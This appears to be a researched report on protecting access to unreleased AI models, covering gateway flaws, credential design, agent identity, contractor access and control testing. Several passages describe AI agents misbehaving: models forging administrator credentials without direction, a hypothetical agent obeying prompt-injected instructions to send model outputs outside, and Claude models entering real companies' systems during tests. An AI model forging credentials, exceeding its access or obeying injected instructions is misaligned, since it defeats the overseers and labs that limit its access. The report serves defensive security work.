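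Google hasn't published measurements of how well this works. *Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026) reported in July that early internal prototypes and deployments were improving detection of access abuse and protection of intellectual property, but it gave no figures for attacks caught or employees wrongly stopped. In comments quoted in InfoQ's *Beyond Zero: Google Publishes Successor to BeyondCorp*, Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, calls the paper aspirational and notes that Google hasn't built all the components.

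If the AI wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 600,000 daily prompts in the earlier example, it would interrupt staff 600 times a day, or each person about once every five working days. That's tolerable if each interruption only requires touching a hardware key. But if each one triggers a containment that only the security team can lift, the team would face 600 cases a day and would probably start approving them without looking closely.

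With agents, the same error rate would be unworkable. At 3,000 requests a second, the system would wrongly flag 86,400 requests in eight hours, or about 29 for each employee. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make nearly all containment decisions itself and send the rest to people. That avoids the review queue, but it also means that a mistake can cut off an innocent researcher before anyone has reviewed the decision.

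AI decisions are also hard to verify. A lab can test all 64 cases of the Heron policy, but it can't test every combination of prompt, job and past behaviour. An update to the model could change its decisions without anyone editing the policy. Asking users to justify a request is a particularly weak challenge, since a thief can get another AI model to write a convincing reason.

Google's answer is to keep the fixed rules, and Adkins and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that a fully dynamic system would be difficult to verify. Keeping the fixed rules is a good answer as long as the AI can only make access stricter, because an attack the AI misses would then leave the lab no worse off than with fixed rules alone.

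Valente and Zalewski also suggest that the AI could eventually skip key touches it classifies as unnecessary, for instance when someone appears at the usual time and place. An intruder who controls an employee's laptop during working hours may fit the same pattern. For a restricted model, the lab should keep the key-touch rule fixed and use AI only to add challenges.

### Okta's internal gateway

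Okta has described its internal AI gateway in unusually concrete detail. Okta is a vendor promoting its own sign-in products, but the design is still a useful example. Staff use a chat page or an API, and both connect to a gateway built on LiteLLM in Okta's private cloud. Okta requires SSO, phishing-resistant MFA and a managed device. It removes access automatically when people leave or change roles, and sends its security team a log of every interaction with the user's name attached.

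Okta built the gateway so that staff could use outside companies' models safely. It filters personal information out of prompts before they leave the company, which matters less for a lab running its own models. Okta's description doesn't cover rules for individual models, limits on volume or what happens when a check fails. Okta says the gateway gives it complete visibility into AI use, but that depends on Okta having blocked employees from using private API keys to reach model providers directly.

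### Flaws in gateway software

A gateway is an attractive target because every prompt passes through it and it holds the credentials for every model behind it. No lab appears to have said that it uses the LiteLLM gateway for its unreleased models, but LiteLLM's problems in 2026 are relevant to any gateway. LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments, according to data from the cloud security company Wiz cited in *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026).

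Some of the flaws were in the access check itself, which had to process input from strangers before it could reject them. In a notice about one of these flaws, Dholakia and Jaffer explain that someone without a login could send a specially written key and, under certain conditions, reach LiteLLM's database. On 8 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, according to MITRE's official record, *CVE-2026-42208*.

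Another flaw could cause a gateway to check permissions for one address and serve a different one. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) reports that LiteLLM worked out the requested address partly from information the sender controlled. Under specific conditions, someone without a login could reach protected management pages. A lab's gateway could have a similar fault if it checked the policy for one model name and then sent the prompt to another model.

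Wiz's researchers found that a second LiteLLM endpoint, used to connect models to outside tools, had its own, weaker credential check. LiteLLM could open a session even when a credential failed this check. Attackers exploited this flaw too. An auditor should therefore test every gateway endpoint with an invalid credential, including those that few employees use.

Other flaws required only an ordinary user's login. Dholakia and Jaffer disclosed that any authenticated user could change the gateway's configuration because LiteLLM didn't check the user's role. In June, The Hacker News reported that attackers were exploiting another flaw, which let any authenticated user run commands on the machine hosting the gateway. At a lab, an attacker with one stolen staff login could use a flaw like this to reach every model the gateway serves.

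Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, of which 9.6%, or about 295, accepted a default master key or required no authentication. Public gateways aren't a fair sample of all installations, since more careful owners may keep theirs off the internet. But an internal gateway with a default key would be just as open to anyone on the lab's network.

New flaws are still appearing. On 6 December 2026, the vulnerability tracker OffSeq listed one with the maximum severity score of 10 that lets someone without a login read files. A patch was available, and the flaw wasn't known to have been exploited. A lab that writes its own gateway avoids these particular flaws, but fewer outsiders will examine its code, so a short list of known flaws wouldn't show that the gateway is safer.

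An access proxy in front of the gateway would help with several of these problems. If it checks the user and device before forwarding anything, an outsider can't send input to the gateway's code. The proxy wouldn't stop an attacker who already has a valid login and a managed laptop, so the lab should also put the gateway's management pages at a separate address that only administrators can reach. The lab could also run a separate gateway for its most restricted models, so that a flaw in the general one wouldn't expose them.

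In March, attackers also published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. One stole credentials and spread to other systems, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)*. In a statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, LiteLLM said it suspected that the attack began with a security scanner used in its build process. Customers who ran the official packaged version were unaffected because it specified exact versions of its components.

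In October attackers did it again, and this time the official packaged versions were malicious too. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a file that the company accidentally made public in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and noted that they needed to revoke the key, but never revoked it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into the tool and found a token with full control of the company's code on GitHub. The token came from a login that had already passed MFA, so GitHub didn't require another check before sensitive changes.

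LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a physical device in its office, to approve each release. That week, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Wang points out that the attacker could also have removed the rule with the first token. At a lab, therefore, no single account should be able to both change the gateway's code and switch off the approval rule.

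The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours on 21 October, but people downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to Wiz figures in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

These attacks make it hard to decide how quickly to update a gateway. A lab that waited 24 hours before installing any new version would have avoided the October release. But the same delay would leave a serious flaw open for a day after the patch came out, when attackers can study the patch to learn how the flaw works. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates, review urgent patches immediately, and block the vulnerable page at the access proxy until the review is finished.

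## Access for programs, AI agents and outside contractors

The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM began with a key that staff had meant to revoke five months earlier. Programs rely on keys like that because a script can't touch a hardware key to sign in. A thief who steals a program's credential can often use it too.

OpenAI's hardware key rule for outside cyber users creates a problem for automated programs. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that if API use requires a hardware key, an authorized person has to log in by hand at least once, which could interrupt automated work. If later requests don't require the key, a thief can steal whatever credential the program uses instead. A lab has to choose between interruptions and the risk of theft, but it can limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential.

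### Three credentials for a script

A long-lived API key is easy to use but also easy to leak. If a researcher commits one to a code repository and later deletes it, anyone who can read the repository's history can still find it in the old versions. Revoking a key takes seconds, but people hesitate because they often don't know which programs will stop working.

If a lab has to keep some API keys, it can give each one an owner and an expiry date, and limit it to a single model and a single network. It can also start every key with the same few characters so that scanning software can find leaked keys in code and chat messages.

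An employee gets a short-lived token for her script through her own login. She runs a login command, which opens her browser, and touches her hardware key. The script then receives a token that lasts perhaps an hour. The token can leak in the same ways as an API key, but a copy in last week's log file will have expired. If the program binds the token to the laptop, using DPoP for example, even an unexpired copy won't work on another machine. To revoke the token, the lab ends her session and sets the gateway to refuse any token that came from it.

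Long jobs are harder to run with short-lived tokens. Running 10,000 test questions at one every three seconds takes 8 hours and 20 minutes, but a one-hour token would expire after 1,200. A refresh token would keep the job going, but it's another long-lived secret. The lab could instead issue a ten-hour token that covers only one model and 10,000 prompts. A thief could still use up the prompts, but the researcher would notice in the morning that her job had stopped early.

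The other option is workload identity, which belongs to a job running on a particular machine instead of to a file on someone's laptop. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from NIST, list an open framework called SPIFFE and its implementation, SPIRE, as one way to provide it. At a lab, a simplified version could have five steps:

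1. The researcher signs in with her hardware key and submits the job to the lab's servers under her name and project.
2. The server that will run the job proves which machine it is, for example with its security chip.
3. A small program on that machine asks the operating system which process wants an identity, and compares the answer with the job's registered description.
4. If they match, the identity service issues a certificate for that job. It lasts an hour, and the machine renews it until the job ends.
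5. The job connects to the inference gateway over mutual TLS and uses the certificate to identify itself.

The researcher never sees a secret, so she can't paste one into a notebook. An intruder who controls the machine can still use the job's identity there, and may be able to copy its private key. Anyone who can submit a job under the same project can get a valid identity without stealing anything, so permission to submit jobs needs the same protection as permission to prompt the model.

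The table assumes that a thief steals each credential at a random moment in its lifetime, then sends two prompts a second with no limit on volume.

| Credential | How it usually leaks | Average prompts before it expires | How the lab withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key that lasts a year | Code, notebooks, logs, messages | About 31.5 million | Revoke the key, once someone knows it has leaked |
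| One-hour token from an employee's login | Malware on her laptop, logs | 3,600, or almost none if bound to the laptop | End her session and refuse its tokens |
| One-hour certificate for a job | An intruder on the server | 3,600 if he copies the private key | Stop the job, refuse its certificate and block renewal |

For unreleased models, a lab could reasonably forbid ordinary API keys. Researchers would use short-lived tokens while they work and submit longer jobs to servers with workload identity. Some old tools won't support either method, and any exceptions made for them need an owner who regularly checks whether they are still necessary.

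### Cloudflare's four unchanged credentials

The October 2023 theft from Okta's support system exposed thousands of Cloudflare's credentials, and Cloudflare meant to replace them all. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare missed one access token and three service account credentials because it wrongly believed nobody used them.

The attackers began probing Cloudflare's systems on 14 November. They used the token, which belonged to a service called Moveworks, to get through Cloudflare's access gateway. They then used a service account belonging to Smartsheet, another outside product. This account had administrator rights in Jira, Cloudflare's bug database, and together with the token it let them into Jira and the company wiki. Another credential belonged to a service account for the source code system. The last credential gave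 access to an Amazon cloud environment that Cloudflare had separated from customer data and its global network.

The attackers searched the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token". They opened 202 of its 194,100 pages and 36 of about two million Jira tickets, including some about bypassing MFA and about Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft. They also viewed 120 code repositories and copied 76 of them to the server that ran Jira. Cloudflare couldn't confirm whether those copies had left the server, so it assumed they had. At a lab, similar searches could reveal API keys in old tickets, the names of unreleased models and the addresses of their servers.

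By then, revoking the four credentials would not have been enough to remove the attackers. On 16 November they had created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, and on 22 November they installed remote-control software on the Jira server.

Cloudflare's other controls stopped the attackers from going much further. They tried and failed to log in to its Okta system and dashboard, get into a console server at a data centre in São Paulo that wasn't yet in use, and reach the systems that build and release its software. Prince and colleagues credit access controls, firewall rules and hardware keys. This is the company's own account, but investigators it hired from CrowdStrike found no activity that it had missed. The hardware keys helped only with logins by people, since the gateway had accepted the Moveworks token without a key.

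An automatic alert exposed the intrusion on 23 November, two minutes after the attackers added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. Cloudflare disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert, but the attackers had already been using it for eight days. Cloudflare saw the last sign of them the next morning. If Cloudflare had let the account connect only from Smartsheet's own network addresses, the attackers might have failed at the first attempt.

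Shorter credential lifetimes would also have helped. The first probing came 27 days after the theft on 18 October, so a credential that lasted two weeks would already have expired. Instead, Cloudflare had to replace more than 5,000 production credentials and examine 4,893 systems, which occupied a large part of its technical staff until 5 January.

Credentials that a lab believes are unused should be among the first it revokes, because revoking an unused credential breaks nothing. If a program does use one, the program stops, its owner complains, and the lab has found a credential that was missing from its records. Cloudflare's mistake is easy to repeat because replacing an unused credential seems pointless.

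### AI agents acting for an employee

An AI agent is also a program, but it chooses many of its own steps, so its owner can't list in advance everything it will do. The simplest way to run one is to let it use an employee's session, which gives it all of that employee's permissions. Valente and Zalewski call this "ambient authority" and count it among the new openings for attackers.

Suppose Maya, the researcher with access to the restricted model Heron, asks a coding agent to find out why a test keeps failing. If the agent uses her session, it can read her email, open every repository she can open and send prompts to Heron. An attacker might have hidden instructions in one of the files it reads, a technique called prompt injection. The agent could follow them and send Heron's answers to an outside address, and the gateway would log the requests only as Maya's.

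The agent should have its own identity so that the lab can tell its requests from Maya's in the log. The lab can then stop the agent without locking her out. If the lab finds a flaw in the agent's software, it can also block every copy at once.

The lab also needs to know who is responsible for the agent, because an agent without a named owner could easily become another forgotten service account. When Maya leaves the Heron project, her agents should lose access too.

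Recording the agent's task gives its access an end date and gives the gateway something to compare its requests with. The task also determines which of Maya's permissions the agent needs, which is usually a small share of them:

| Permission | Maya | Her agent on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Heron | 300 times in 24 hours | 50 times in total, out of her 300 |
| Read code | All research repositories | The one that contains the test |
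| Change code | Yes | Suggest changes for her to review |
| Create an API key | With a key touch | Never |
| Read her email | Yes | No |
| Duration | While she is on the project | Until 6 p.m. today |

An extension of OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access, can carry most of this information. Maya's software sends the identity provider her token and the agent's credential, and receives a new token that identifies both and lists the narrower permissions. The gateway checks each request against what the task allows and what Maya may do at that moment. If she lost her access at noon, the agent's next request would fail even though its token was valid until six.

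Some agents start other agents. Each new agent should get no more than part of its parent's permissions, and they should all share one prompt limit. Otherwise, an agent limited to 50 prompts could start ten helpers with 50 each, and together they could send 550.

Valente and Zalewski want an industry standard for labelling every request with the agent, the person who controls it and the task. Labels would make investigations much easier, but the gateway has to get the labels from a signed token, because an agent under an attacker's influence could write any task description.

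The hardest part is deciding what an agent needs before it starts. Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and what should happen when an agent combines information from several sources into an answer that may be more sensitive than any of them. One approach is to start the agent with few permissions and let it request more. But if it asks Maya 40 times a day, she will probably start approving requests without reading them, as people do with repeated MFA prompts. It would be better for the agent to submit a plan first, so that Maya can approve most of the permissions together and review only the unusual ones separately.

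For separate identities to work, agents must also be unable to create them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models forged administrator credentials for an internal service without an outside attacker directing them. A lab should therefore keep the service that signs agents' tokens on machines where no agent can run code.

### Standards for agent identity

NIST published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* in January 2026. In a concept paper the next month, Booth and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies. SPIFFE could identify a running agent, OAuth could limit its rights, and SCIM could create and remove its accounts across many systems. They are also interested in tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from. That could help with prompt injection, because a gateway could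 be stricter with an agent that had just read an unknown web page.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Drawing on public comments, NIST later warned that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. Cloudflare's forgotten service accounts are one example. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) discussed the design of identity systems for agents.

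In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how US agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including API tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

The agent project was still at an early stage in November. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), invited further comments and listed a draft project description as a later step. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI".) A lab needs to control agents' access before the guide is finished, but most of the standards the concept paper lists are already in use.

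The project will begin with agents that a company runs itself and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. A lab whose partners want to connect their own agents to an unreleased model will have to write its own rules. The simplest rule is to treat each agent as acting for a named person at the partner, with a specified task and end date.

### The Claude Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted access to it because of its hacking abilities. Eleven outside launch partners and about 40 other organizations could use it for defensive work, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model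 since the day of the announcement.

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment, and that it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The statement doesn't confirm that anyone gained access, how they did it or how long they had it.

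The rest comes from Bloomberg's reporting, much of which other outlets repeated. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) gives the fullest version. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. They found the model using details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI. They reportedly guessed the web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models.

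The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is fairly strong evidence that it could use the model. The evidence for how it got access is weaker. Bloomberg's unnamed source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models, but nothing public confirms this.

Later accounts differ on details that matter for security. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the contractor's worker opened the model to colleagues, while SiliconANGLE describes access by members of a forum. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, an executive at another security company says that the users reportedly just changed a model name. He was commenting from outside the investigation, but if he's right, a credential for one model also worked for another,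 which would be a failure of per-model authorization.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published separate findings about the incident. It may be the same event as the breach of Anthropic's human feedback platforms that became known later, or a related one, since both involved contractors and Mythos Preview. However, the contractors in that breach exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, whereas Bloomberg described an existing login and a guessed address. Anthropic's April statement isn't detailed enough to show whether the two are connected.

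Several controls might have stopped the group, depending on facts that aren't public:

| Control | When it would have helped | What isn't known |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization for each model | The contractor's account wasn't supposed to reach Mythos Preview | Which models the account was allowed to use |
| Credentials bound to a managed device | The group copied the credentials to its own computers | Whether it did, or worked through the contractor's machine |
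| A random web address | The group had no other way to find the model | Whether the account could list available models |
| Alerts for unusual use | Several people used one account from different places | What the vendor and Anthropic logged |

Per-model authorization is the most likely of these to have worked. Someone with permission to use a model would normally know its address, so the reported guess suggests that the contractor didn't have permission. In that case, the gateway should have refused the request even though the guess was right. If the contractor did have permission, the main failure was sharing the account, and a bound credential would have helped more.

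A hardware key at login might not have helped much. If the contractor took part willingly, they could have touched the key themselves and then shared the session.

Detection seems to have been slow, though how slow is unclear. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice, so a filter for dangerous prompts might not have flagged anything. An identity-based alert could have worked better, such as one triggered when a contractor's account used Mythos Preview on launch day without an assigned project. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the group still had access when the story came out. No public source establishes when Anthropic ended that access.

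### Rules for outside users

A lab can reduce the risk from contractors and partners by issuing them laptops, requiring them all to use the lab's gateway, giving access only to named individuals, and setting end dates for that access.

Lab-issued laptops give the strongest protection. The lab can bind every credential to them, and can check and lock them, as Okta decided to do with outside companies' devices after the breach at Sitel. A contractor can still photograph the screen or let a friend use the laptop, but a group in several cities can't easily share one laptop every day. Issuing laptops is practical for a few dozen contractors, but much less so for every engineer at 50 partner organizations. For those partners, the lab could accept partner-managed devices and hardware-key logins, and have someone check that the partner enforces both.

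The gateway rule is more important and costs less. A vendor's software should pass each person's own token to the lab's gateway. If the vendor keeps one master credential and lets its staff use the model through its own system, the lab can't see who sent a prompt and depends on the vendor to remove people's access. Partners may object that their prompts are confidential, especially if they are using the model to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. The lab could delete the text of prompts sooner than its records of the user, model, time and volume.

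Individual accounts also make it easier to act on a suspicion. If 30 people share one key, revoking it to stop one suspect interrupts the work of the other 29, so the lab may wait for more evidence. A security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed guessed that thousands of people had access to Mythos Preview through the partner companies, and thought a leak was bound to happen. A lab with a list of named users would know how many people had access.

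End dates on accounts matter because partners often forget to report that someone has left. Suppose 50 organizations have 40 users each, or 2,000 users. If 2% of them leave and are replaced each month, and the partners report nothing, there will be 480 outdated accounts after a year. If every account expired after 90 days unless a manager at the partner renewed it by name, an outdated account would stay open for 45 days on average, and there would be about 60 at any time. Most of this benefit is lost if the manager renews the whole list with one click.

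The lab must also check the places where outsiders run the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests built by one evaluation partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. They were also running without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. None of the cases involved a stolen login, so an agreement with an evaluator should cover the network around the model as well as who may use it, and the lab should test the isolation itself before the first run.

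### METR's access at Anthropic

Independent evaluators need unusually deep access. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the raw text of their reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. An attacker who took over one evaluator's laptop might reach the unreleased models of four competitors. The evaluator can reduce that risk by using a separate device and login for each lab.

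In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, which is more than its other evaluators get. *An update on independent evaluators* compares the six to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

Security and deep access are fairly compatible here because the group is so small. Six named people can each have a lab laptop, two hardware keys and an end date for their access, and the gateway can apply the same rules to them as to staff. Their access can also improve the lab's security. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents and found several new vulnerabilities, which would have been much harder from outside.

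Unlike employees, evaluators may need to write findings that the lab won't like. Security software on a lab laptop can also let the lab read their notes and drafts. Evaluators could prompt models on the lab's laptop and write reports on their own organization's computer, with an agreed way to move test results between the two.

The lab's power to cancel an evaluator's account creates a similar problem, since the lab could end an awkward investigation and call the cancellation a security measure. But the lab still has to be able to act within minutes if it suspects a theft. The contract could let the lab suspend an account immediately but require it to explain the suspension to the evaluator's employer and provide a replacement login within a day.

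## Testing the controls and finding what they miss

METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A lab can't repeat an exercise like that every week, but it can work out which attacks each control should stop, then run short tests to see whether it does.

### Six attacks and five controls

The table shows how each control works alone, assuming the lab has set it up well. For example, staff can sign in only with a hardware key, and anyone who loses both keys has to visit the office. "Stops" means the attack fails unless the attacker finds another flaw.

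| Attack | Hardware keys | Strict recovery | Device checks | Bound sessions | Per-request authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated push prompts (Uber, 2022) | Stops: no prompt to approve | Does nothing: no reset involved | Stops: attacker has no lab laptop | Does nothing: attacker starts his own session | Limits: victim's models only, up to a cap |
| Relay phishing (Twilio, 2022) | Stops: key won't sign for a fake site | Does nothing: no reset involved | Stops: login comes from attacker's computer | Does nothing: session binds to attacker's computer | Limits: same rules and cap |
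| Help-desk impersonation (Okta's customers, 2023) | Does nothing: attacker gets his own key | Stops: impostor must show up with ID | Limits: help desk might enrol his laptop too | Does nothing: session binds to attacker's computer | Limits: same rules and cap |
| Copied session token (Okta, 2023) | Does nothing: victim has already signed in | Does nothing: no reset involved | Limits: helps only if repeated after sign-in | Stops: copy lacks the laptop's private key | Limits: same rules and cap |
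| Controlled laptop (Sitel, 2022) | Limits: attacker can't touch the key | Does nothing: no reset involved | Limits: may notice disabled security software | Limits: attacker must stay on the laptop | Limits: same rules and cap |
| Leaked API key (LiteLLM, 2026) | Does nothing: programs don't touch keys | Does nothing: no reset involved | Limits: helps only if it covers programs | Stops: if bound tokens replace API keys | Limits: one model, up to a cap |

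The number of marks a control gets is a poor measure of its value. Strict recovery does nothing against five of the six attacks, but without it, a caller could register his own key and get around everyone else's hardware keys. Per-request authorization doesn't fully stop any of the attacks, but it limits the damage from all six, even after an attacker has got past the other controls. None of the controls reliably stops an attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop, so the lab has to rely on detecting him and limiting what he can get.

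### Tests with a yes-or-no answer

For these tests, the lab should get permission from each system's owner, use test accounts and test laptops, and send only harmless prompts. The time limits are examples.

| Question | Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a copied session work on a second machine? | Copy a cookie from one test laptop to another, then try the chat page and the API | Both refuse, immediately or within five minutes if the lab uses DBSC | Either returns an answer after that |
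| Does an unpatched laptop lose access in time? | Hold back a patch on a hardened laptop and leave a chat open | Restricted models stop answering at the three-day deadline | The open chat keeps working until the next sign-in |
| Does a dismissed employee's running session end? | Mark a fictional employee as dismissed while her chat, script and agent are running | All three stop within five minutes | Any of them gets another answer |
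| Can anyone reach a model server without the gateway? | Send a prompt straight to each server from a staff laptop and a research machine | Every server refuses, and the security team gets an alert | A server answers, or nobody gets an alert |

A request can be refused for a reason other than the control being tested. If the second machine in the first test is a personal computer, the device check may reject it even though the session isn't bound. The tester should therefore use another managed laptop in the same tier. Before each test, the tester should also confirm that an ordinary request works, because every request fails when the gateway is down.

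How long a dismissed employee's script keeps running after the company tries to cancel their access can show what went wrong. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), the draft of guidelines that NIST finalized in September 2026, recommends that access tokens last no more than an hour. If the script stops after 50 minutes, the cancellation probably failed and the token expired. If it is still running after two hours, the token may last too long, or something may be renewing it.

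Testing account recovery is harder because the result depends on who answers the phone. A tester could call the help desk and pretend to be a colleague who has agreed to take part. If each call has a 10% chance of fooling an agent, a single call will probably miss the problem, but 20 calls have about an 88% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.9^20). The lab shouldn't punish agents who are fooled. Cloudflare didn't reprimand the three employees who entered their passwords on a fake page in 2022, because it wants staff to report mistakes.

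A control that passes in March may fail in April after someone changes a setting. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a progress report on its own security, includes the lesson that basic controls last only if the company validates them continuously instead of auditing them periodically. A lab could run the copied-session and model-server tests automatically every night. Anthropic hires outside specialists to simulate attacks, but its 2025 description of this work focuses on protecting model weights and doesn't mention tests of its internal chat page.

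### Coverage and the remaining accounts

A lab should track the share of staff whose accounts accept nothing weaker than a hardware key. If 98% of 3,000 staff meet this standard, 60 accounts are still open to phishing. An attacker doesn't need to know which ones, since he can send a fake login page to everybody. The table uses an assumed 5% chance that each exposed employee falls for the page, independently of the others.

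| Coverage | Exposed accounts | Chance that at least one employee falls for it |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60 | 95% |
| 99.5% | 15 | 54% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 14% |

The risk also depends on whose accounts are exposed. Three exposed administrator accounts could be worse than 60 belonging to employees who can't use any unreleased model. The lab should therefore report the figure separately for administrators and for users of restricted models, and aim for 100% in both groups.

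Microsoft's figures for its own staff show that phishing-resistant MFA can reach very high coverage. In April 2025, Microsoft reported it on 92% of "employee productivity accounts". Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), published that November, gives 99.6% of employees and devices, and the July 2026 edition gives 99.97% of "user/device pairs". At that rate, a lab with 6,000 pairs would have about two without it.

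However, the three percentages count different things, so they only roughly measure progress. Practical 365's *Practical Protection* notes that the 92% excludes service accounts. A lab should publish what it counted alongside the percentage, and count programs' credentials separately.

The weaker routes into an account can take some work to find, because one account may be able to reset another. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) applies a method called account access graphs to real users' accounts. The graph shows every way to sign in to or recover an account, including through other accounts, and the method scores the security of the different routes. A lab could build such graphs automatically and rate each account by its weakest route.

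### Exceptions, sessions and ownerless credentials

The lab should track how many exceptions it has and how old the oldest one is. Twelve exceptions with an average age of 30 days could be eleven from last week and one from ten months ago. In 2025, Anthropic planned to improve its metrics for resolving exceptions on time, but it hasn't published any results.

The time to end a stolen session should be measured from the first report of trouble until the last stolen token stops working. For example, in Bradbury's timeline of the 2023 Okta breach, Okta disabled the compromised service account a day after identifying it, but 20 days passed between 1Password's first report and the revocation of the last stolen tokens.

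Every credential should have a known owner. To find any that don't, the lab can compare all the credentials its gateway accepts with its current lists of staff and projects. It should include credentials that nobody has used recently, since in 2023 Cloudflare failed to replace four that it thought were unused. Microsoft reports removing 1.4 million unused applications, which suggests how many can build up at a large company.

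Microsoft also reported in 2025 that it had detected and remediated 99.5% of the working passwords and keys in code. This figure is hard to interpret because a scanner can't count the ones it misses. A lab could get a better estimate by planting fake keys in its code and seeing how many the scanner finds.

### Measured effects of MFA

Two large studies have measured how often MFA stops attackers. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) covers business accounts that used Microsoft's identity provider between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers used the results to estimate the share of all accounts that attackers had taken over. The estimates were 0.0079% of accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of accounts without it, a reduction of 99.22%.

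Those rates include many accounts that nobody attacked. For a harder test, Meyer and colleagues examined 7,861 accounts that had MFA and that attackers had tried to enter with leaked passwords. MFA failed in 1.66% of cases with text messages, 0.99% with app codes and 0.97% with push notifications.

These low rates are less reassuring for a lab. If attackers had the passwords of 3,000 staff who used app codes, a 0.99% failure rate would give them about 30 accounts. Attackers who target an AI lab may also be more persistent than the average attacker in the sample. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the MFA app they tested. Companies that turn on MFA may also be more careful in other ways.

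Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, separated attacks by type. The team, from Google and New York University, studied more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts, using records from February to May 2018:

| Challenge | Phishing attacks blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt on the user's device | 99% | 90% |
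| Text-message code | 96% | 76% |

The second column is more relevant to a lab, but it is based on only 453 challenges across 214 accounts. The study also began with passwords that attackers had stolen, so it may underestimate modern relay phishing, which steals the password and the code together.

Extra login challenges also caused trouble for legitimate users. In a sample of 1.2 million users, 52% failed the challenge, though 97% got into their accounts within a short time. Many weren't expecting a challenge, so employees who use the same hardware key every day should fail much less often. A lab that adds surprise challenges should still expect more calls to its help desk.

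Neither study gives a failure rate for hardware keys, though Doerfler and colleagues recommend them for people at high risk. Cloudflare wrote in 2022 that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing attacks since introducing hardware keys. This is encouraging, but both companies could have missed some attacks.

### The limits of case reports

The attack on Cloudflare tested the hardware keys of only three employees, so it can't show how often keys stop relay phishing. A method that failed half the time would still block all three attempts one time in eight (0.5^3). The way WebAuthn works is a stronger argument for hardware keys than the outcome of this attack.

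Published cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because some victims never discover the breach and others don't disclose it. Those that do publish rely on what they find in their logs, and Okta's investigators overlooked the attacker's downloads for 14 days. A victim that sells security products also has a reason to emphasize the ones that worked.

Much of the public evidence for device checks, bound sessions and per-request authorization comes from case reports and companies' accounts of their own systems. Google, for instance, reported a "significant reduction" in session theft with DBSC but gave no figure. A lab can use these reports to learn which attacks are possible, but it needs to test its own controls to find out whether they stop those attacks.

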